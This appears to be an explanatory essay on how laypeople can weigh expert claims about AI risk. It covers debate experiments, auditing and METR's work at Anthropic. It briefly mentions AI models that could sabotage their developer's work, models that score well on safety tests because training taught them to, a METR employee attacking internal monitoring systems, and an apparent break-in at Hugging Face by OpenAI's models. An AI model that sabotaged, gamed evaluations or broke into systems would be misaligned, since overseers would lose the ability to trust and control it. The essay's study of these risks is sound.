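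Levy (2024) objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating. Goldman had already warned that a quick, smooth answer may reflect only coaching. Judging experts by how they handle objections is therefore a good way to expose people who ignore them, but it won't expose someone who answers skillfully and is wrong.

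### Agreement in numbers

Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Hearing the endorsement should then multiply a listener's odds by 0.6/0.2, or 3. A listener who started at even odds should now have odds of 3 to 1, which is a 75% probability that the claim is true.

The effect of a second endorsement depends on how the second expert reached it. The listener should multiply the odds by

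P(second endorses, given that the first did and the claim is true) / P(second endorses, given that the first did and the claim is false)

If the second expert works independently and is just as reliable, the ratio is again 3. If the second always repeats the first, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Goldman shows that this can also happen when the second expert doesn't always copy the first. For example, if the second agrees 80% of the time whether the first is right or wrong, the agreement adds nothing (0.8/0.8 = 1).

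Most real experts are somewhere in between. If the second expert copies the first half the time and investigates independently otherwise, the ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33:

| Second expert | Odds after both | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates independently | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Copies half the time | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Always copies | 3 to 1 | 75% |

An open letter with a thousand signatures may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. If all the signatories rely on one person's argument, together they only multiply the odds by 3. Two independent experts on the other side would outweigh them, leaving the odds at 3 to 1 against the letter's claim.

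Levy doubts that outsiders can tell how independent experts are of each other. Scientists must constantly rely on one another's work, and it takes knowledge of the field to distinguish healthy reliance from groupthink. But a reporter can at least ask whether a second expert examined anything that the first didn't. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests on Mythos 5, so its findings add more than the opinion of someone who has only read Anthropic's system card.

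Experts have no consensus on AI catastrophe for others to follow. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Their answers to other questions varied greatly with the wording. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it did not give the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. Such a large gap suggests that the researchers' views were not settled.

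Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until experts reach a consensus. A legislator can suspend judgment about the size of the risk but still has to decide on precautions, because voting for none is also a decision.

### Credentials and interests

Anderson ranks expertise in eight levels, from laypeople up to leaders of a field who have won its major prizes. Readers can use the ranking to quickly rule out many commentators, but it doesn't settle the dispute over AI. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both warned that AI could cause human extinction. The award recognized work on building neural networks, which doesn't qualify someone to forecast how societies will respond to them, and no degree certifies expertise in AI catastrophe.

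Experts' interests are easier to look up. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of papers funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. That is a reason to discount a company's assurances about its own model and to ask who pays any outsider who repeats them, especially an auditor.

It's harder to judge warnings by the interests of the people who give them. Amodei's 25% estimate could hurt Anthropic's sales, but critics of AI companies argue that such warnings also advertise how powerful the products are, and may encourage rules that burden smaller rivals. Everyone else in the dispute has some stake in it too. LeCun has started a company that is developing a different kind of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*.

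When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. (OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back former employees' shares.) His refusal is strong evidence that he believes what he says, but he could still be wrong about probabilities.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date next century, but on that date anyone there can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

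This method works poorly for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check them. The best substitute is to see how the same people did on shorter-term questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put both kinds of question to AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects). The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups also forecast when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts expected it in about 2030 and the superforecasters in about 2035, but it happened in July 2025.

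When the institute compared individual forecasters in 2025, it found no clear link between their accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction, so the more worried group can't be assumed to have the better record. Being right about mathematics contests is evidence about the speed of progress, but someone who is right about that can still be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI.

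Luck can also produce an impressive record. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, on average about one of them will get all ten right. A reader should therefore ask for all of a forecaster's predictions, including the failures. Ajeya Cotra made this easier by admitting in the title of an essay that she had underestimated AI "again."

### Whether a web search is enough

Anderson tested her checklists on global warming, using only information from the first few results of a simple Google search or from prominent links in them. Wikipedia was enough, since it led her to a survey of published papers in which 75% accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. It also covered a petition against the theory with 31,072 signatures. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found only one active researcher.

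But many Americans hadn't made these judgments. The share who believed that most scientists thought warming was happening fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. Anderson blames misleading news reports, people's habit of mixing with those who agree with them, and their tendency to trust experts whose conclusions suit their values. In one experiment she cites, when a well-qualified scientist called warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian, community-minded values accepted the scientist as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical, individualist values. When the scientist called it a low risk, the figures were 51% and 86%.

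Searching online can even make people more likely to believe false stories. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, asked people to judge recent news stories, some of them false. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, which describes a sample of 3,006 people, those encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information.

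Climate science had decades of published research and a carefully maintained encyclopedia article. A safety claim about a new model has neither on the day the company publishes it, so the first search results may only repeat the announcement. The answer at the top of the page may also come from an AI system made by that company or a rival.

Levy has a more basic objection. He accepts that people use criteria like these, but thinks the criteria only extend trust from sources people already rely on to new ones. Someone who trusts national academies of science will find the climate consensus convincing, while someone who thinks the academies are corrupt will see their agreement as more proof of corruption. This is a good reason not to expect a checklist to help people who trust the wrong sources. It is a weaker objection to a reporter using one, because both sides can usually agree on who employs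 an expert and whether a prediction with a deadline came true.

### Listening to AI systems argue

In 2018 three researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei, proposed that people could supervise very capable AI by having two systems argue opposite sides of a question. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one. Non-experts have since judged such debates in several experiments.

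*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early success with debate between AI models. People answered questions about a story they hadn't read, after two models that had read it argued for different answers. Software marked which of the models' quotations really came from the text. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate.

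Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on a subject people already had opinions about. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half skeptical, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The judges could question the AI debaters, which cited reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after the debates. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

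The single adviser was persuasive even when it was wrong. It argued against judges' initial answers, and 74.7% of judges gave up their answer when it was wrong, but so did 50.7% when it was right. So when an adviser like this talks someone out of an opinion, the odds that the adviser is right should rise by a factor of only about 1.5 (0.747/0.507).

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it again did not improve. Accuracy started below 50% because about half the participants were chosen for holding a false belief about the topic. The percentages imply that only about 92 people judged these debates, so although their accuracy clearly improved,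 their final score isn't clearly better than chance.

| Subject | Accuracy before or without debate | Accuracy with debate | Evidence the debaters could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story the judge hadn't read | 60% | 88% | Quotations that software had checked |
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | Cited sources |
| Unfamiliar technologies | 41.3% | 57.6% | Their own arguments |

The experiments differ too much to compare the gains directly, but the best result came when judges could rely on some of the evidence without having to trust either debater.

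Accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to confident votes. Discussing the debate afterwards added nothing. Replacing the people with weaker AI models gave mixed results. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: unnecessary jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or repeated appeals to an early impression. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers used only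 tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the tricks in ordinary debates may be weaker.

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may not be due to speaking order, because there were only four stories and the order was fixed within each. The two stories in which the truthful side went first may just have been easier.

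Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used a trick, though those who could were less likely to agree with that side. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The people who focused on evidence may have been better judges anyway, but looking for evidence instead of style does no harm. Someone who asks two chatbots to argue about a safety claim could ask each for the passage in the system card that supports its case, and look it up.

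### Juries and citizens' assemblies

Courts have long asked non-experts to choose between expert witnesses. In the United States, a judge first decides whether an expert's methods are sound enough for the jury to hear the testimony, and may consider whether the work has passed peer review and whether other scientists accept it. Jurors then hear both sides question the witnesses, but as Goldman points out, they can't look up an expert's track record.

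In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that went to juries. The judges agreed with the juries 78% of the time and disagreed no more often when the evidence was difficult. This suggests that difficult evidence doesn't leave jurors hopelessly confused, although judges may misunderstand such evidence too.

Jurors seem to fall back on credentials when they can't follow the testimony. In a 1996 experiment by Joel Cooper and colleagues, mock jurors watched a trial about whether a chemical had made someone ill. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive when the testimony was in complicated language, but made little difference when it was in plain language. A legislator questioning an AI company's scientist could therefore insist on plain language, so that the committee judges what the scientist says rather than their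 credentials.

A citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen people time to hear experts and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair heard from specialists on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended liberalizing the law. Voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. But abortion is largely a question of values, so the referendum result doesn't show that the members were good at settling technical disputes.

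In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each heard from expert witnesses and then decided whether they would accept a more accurate AI system that couldn't explain its decisions. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but put more weight on explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The jurors didn't have to work out how accurate the systems were, because the scenarios included that information.

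An assembly on AI risk could similarly hear from Kokotajlo and Narayanan and recommend precautions for as long as the two disagree, even if its members couldn't tell who was right. An organizer who invited only one side could largely decide the result. Denmark's consensus conferences, which began in 1987, reduce this danger by letting a panel of about 15 citizens write the questions and help choose the experts who answer them.

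## Auditors of AI companies: pay, access and publication

Most experts who argue about an AI company's models have read only public documents, but an auditor gets to see more. In exchange, the auditor usually accepts limits on what it can publish, so readers get a better-informed opinion but not all of the evidence behind it. The value of that opinion depends on who chose and paid the auditor, what the company let the auditor see, and who controlled the final text.

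### The case for auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that independent experts should examine the leading AI companies from the inside, much as accountants examine a company's books. Their case runs roughly like this:

1. Users, investors, insurers and governments need to know whether a company's safety claims are true.
2. Much of the evidence is confidential for good reasons. A detailed account of how a company blocks questions about weapons, for example, would help people get around the block.
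3. Most people couldn't interpret the evidence even if they had it.
4. So a company can't give the public good reason to trust its claims just by publishing more.
5. The company's own judgment isn't enough either. It profits from releasing a model, and its staff may talk each other out of their doubts.
6. Independent experts should therefore examine the confidential evidence and publish conclusions that other people can rely on.

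Some evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to publish, but a company can also call embarrassing evidence confidential, and outsiders can't tell the difference. Some evidence doesn't take an expert to read. For example, a reporter needed only patience to find that a Pennsylvania county had lost its voting machine records.

The public now has to judge the auditor, which is the larger difficulty. For elections, Germany's constitutional court refused to accept official certification as a substitute for checks by voters. AI companies face no such rule, but their auditors still have to earn trust. Goldman's criterion about experts' interests also applies to the paper, because some co-authors work for organizations that do this kind of assessment. These organizations include METR and UL Solutions, which grew out of the laboratory that rates safes.

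Brundage and colleagues don't think all audits deserve the same confidence, so they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly examines one system | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
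| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and verifies more claims directly | No |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out that the company deceived it about anything important | No |

When an auditor working at AAL-1 finds no problem, that finding holds only if the company's information was honest and reasonably complete. No auditor can yet promise to catch a company that sets out to deceive it. A journalist who reads that a model "passed an independent audit" could ask at which level the auditor worked, or which of the company's statements the auditor accepted without checking.

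### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. She argues that an auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be false, and that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to meet that standard. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

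There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a test of its behavior because training taught it to do well on such tests. No company has published claims that cover all the important questions about this risk.

An auditor who announces that the risk is low is therefore giving an opinion on an open scientific question. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgment. She expects three benefits:

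- Companies could learn which safety methods work for their rivals. They find it hard to share such details privately, for legal and social reasons.
- Scientists who don't profit from faster AI development could join the discussion about standards.
- Other experts could tell which investigators were competent, so a company would gain less by choosing a friendly one.

METR tried to work this way when it investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It published its methods, but not its code or prompts. Cotra tells readers that if they read the investigation carefully, their interpretation "is about as good as mine."

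Cotra agrees with Brundage and colleagues that what companies now publish is inadequate, that independent people need access to secret material, and that some of it will have to stay secret. Brundage and colleagues also accept that audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against, and Cotra wants evidence first because those standards don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors evaluate a company's practices as well as check its statements.

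The main difference is what the public would get. Under the auditing proposal, a company's board and sometimes a regulator would read the full report, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. Cotra wants the public version to include the evidence wherever possible.

An auditor's word may be enough for a precise claim, such as that two employees must approve any copying of a model. But two honest auditors could see the same evidence and disagree on a verdict like "low," so Cotra has the better argument there. Her approach doesn't let non-experts check the verdict directly, but it gives them many more experts to ask.

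### What changed when companies stopped paying

Publishing the evidence is one way to keep auditors honest. Another is to change who chooses and pays them, which a large experiment in India tested.

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. Audit teams had to have scientific qualifications and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and anyone who filed false reports could lose the right to work as an auditor.

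*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system produced little reliable information. Factories that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 then). Taking and analyzing all the readings would have cost more than that at most factories, so some auditors probably hadn't taken them.

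The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system:

1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of such a check, but the agency's visits were unannounced.
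4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The same agency also made unannounced visits to some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions. Under that system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

Many of the false readings were just under the pollution limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than readings far below it. Someone with many of the audit reports could have noticed this cluster without measuring any pollution.

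Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit.

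Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one helped, though other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect. They warn that the findings may not apply to other industries.

Nobody can measure the risk from an AI model the way an agency can remeasure a factory's wastewater. The closest equivalent would be for a second team, chosen by someone other than the company, to repeat a random sample of the first team's work. The experiment also relied on a regulator that could close a factory, so a truthful report had consequences.

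Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose an oversight body modeled on the one that a 2002 law created for auditors of American public companies. But Duflo and colleagues, writing after that law passed, knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Gujarat's old system also had nominal oversight, so it would be a mistake to add a supervisor without changing how auditors are paid. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

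### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best-documented outside examination of an AI company so far. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and that METR would publish its results.

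Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. A reporter can check Accenture's independence by asking whether it also earns money from selling or installing Anthropic's products.

METR had already started its largest project at the company. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much faster Anthropic's research was going and how much of the increase was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

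METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 when it made different choices in the analysis, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

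A reader who sees only those figures could reasonably suspect that "twice as fast" is too high or too low. METR had seen much more but couldn't publish most of it.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions.

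METR listed which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. Even this was awkward, because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

In its March review of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) examined five redactions. Anthropic had labeled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that the text removed in one of those four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property.

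| METR's review | What Anthropic removed | METR's view of the removals |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, March 2026 | Five passages | Publishing them wouldn't have helped the public much, with a reservation about part of one |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Nothing | None needed |
| Speed of research, November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | The conclusions drew heavily on it |

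Anthropic described the November redactions as removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." That may be a good reason, since anyone worried about the pace of AI wouldn't want to help other developers go faster. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position would have given the same reason to protect a commercial advantage. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. A committee with subpoena power could ask a second group of experts to read the unredacted report.

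METR also writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible meanings, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points. METR did what an auditor is supposed to do, but Cotra had hoped for more. She was worried about this situation, in which readers need the evidence because the experts' judgment could go either way.

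Evaluators also have to negotiate over what they publish. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who had just run a months-long investigation of several AI companies, complains that groups like METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to share.

METR's access still gave the public information that no outsider could have found. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up the company's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been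 more informative than "less than two."

Nothing in the public sentence was clearly false, but a reporter could not have learned from it how unsure the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thinks the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

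### Whether METR is independent

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

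Gyges also thinks METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no money from the companies but accepts free tokens for running their models. Gyges argues that these tokens are worth millions of dollars.

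METR's funding has indirect links to Anthropic too. Coefficient Giving, a large donor to work on AI risk, once supported the research center that METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works there and is married to the company's president. METR also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

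*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. METR uses the tokens AI companies provide for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they are a general subsidy, and a reporter could ask what they are worth each year. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably manage without one company's tokens.

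METR has also criticized Anthropic in public. When METR reviewed the company's February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's "very low" rating on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

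METR's need for access affects its work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR admits that it depends on strong working relationships with them. It let companies withdraw from the project quietly and challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering statements that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with its main findings. METR stands by the report's conclusions.

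What METR revealed about the August report shows that it does provide some check, contrary to Gyges, who is nonetheless right that it isn't like a bank supervisor. Auditors in Gujarat skewed their reports to keep their clients. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need Anthropic to keep giving it access. In both of its reviews of the risks from automated research, METR disagreed with parts of Anthropic's case and accepted the overall rating. That may well have been the correct conclusion, but the hardest test of METR's independence would be telling Anthropic that a risk is much higher than the company says, and METR hasn't done that in these reviews.

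### The White House deadline

More companies will soon have auditors. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in early December they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has committed to:

- By December 31, 2026: form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
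- By January 31, 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews whether the company is complying.

The commitments are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they might use. Those standards will be internal, so a company could pass an audit against rules it wrote itself.

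"Hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. A company could improve on this by letting someone else choose the auditor, or by paying into a common fund.

On January 1, a reporter can check the simplest part of the promise by asking all six companies for the auditor's name and contract. If a company won't release the contract, it can still answer questions about the terms.

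### Questions to ask about any audit

A non-expert can put the same five questions to an accountant, a safety laboratory or an AI evaluator. For METR's November report, the answers are mostly public:

| Question | Answer for METR's November report |
|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor? | Anthropic invited METR. Donors fund METR, and Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. |
| What could it see? | Internal data, about 15 staff interviews and the private version of the August risk report. Anthropic supplied the data. |
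| Who could block publication? | Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions. |
| What did the company remove, and does the auditor say it matters? | Most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says so and describes the important gaps. |
| What would make the finding expire? | New models, or a change in how much of the research AI does. |

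If an auditor won't say who paid it or whether its report leaves anything out, a reader has little reason to rely on the result. Good answers to these questions don't prove that the audit is right, because even an independent team with full access can make a mistake. An auditor friendly to the company may also reach the correct conclusion.

People often forget to ask when a finding expires. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when any of them is no longer met. An AI audit can be out of date within weeks, unlike an accountant's report on last year's books, which stays true of that year. If METR is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. The company released Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report came out.
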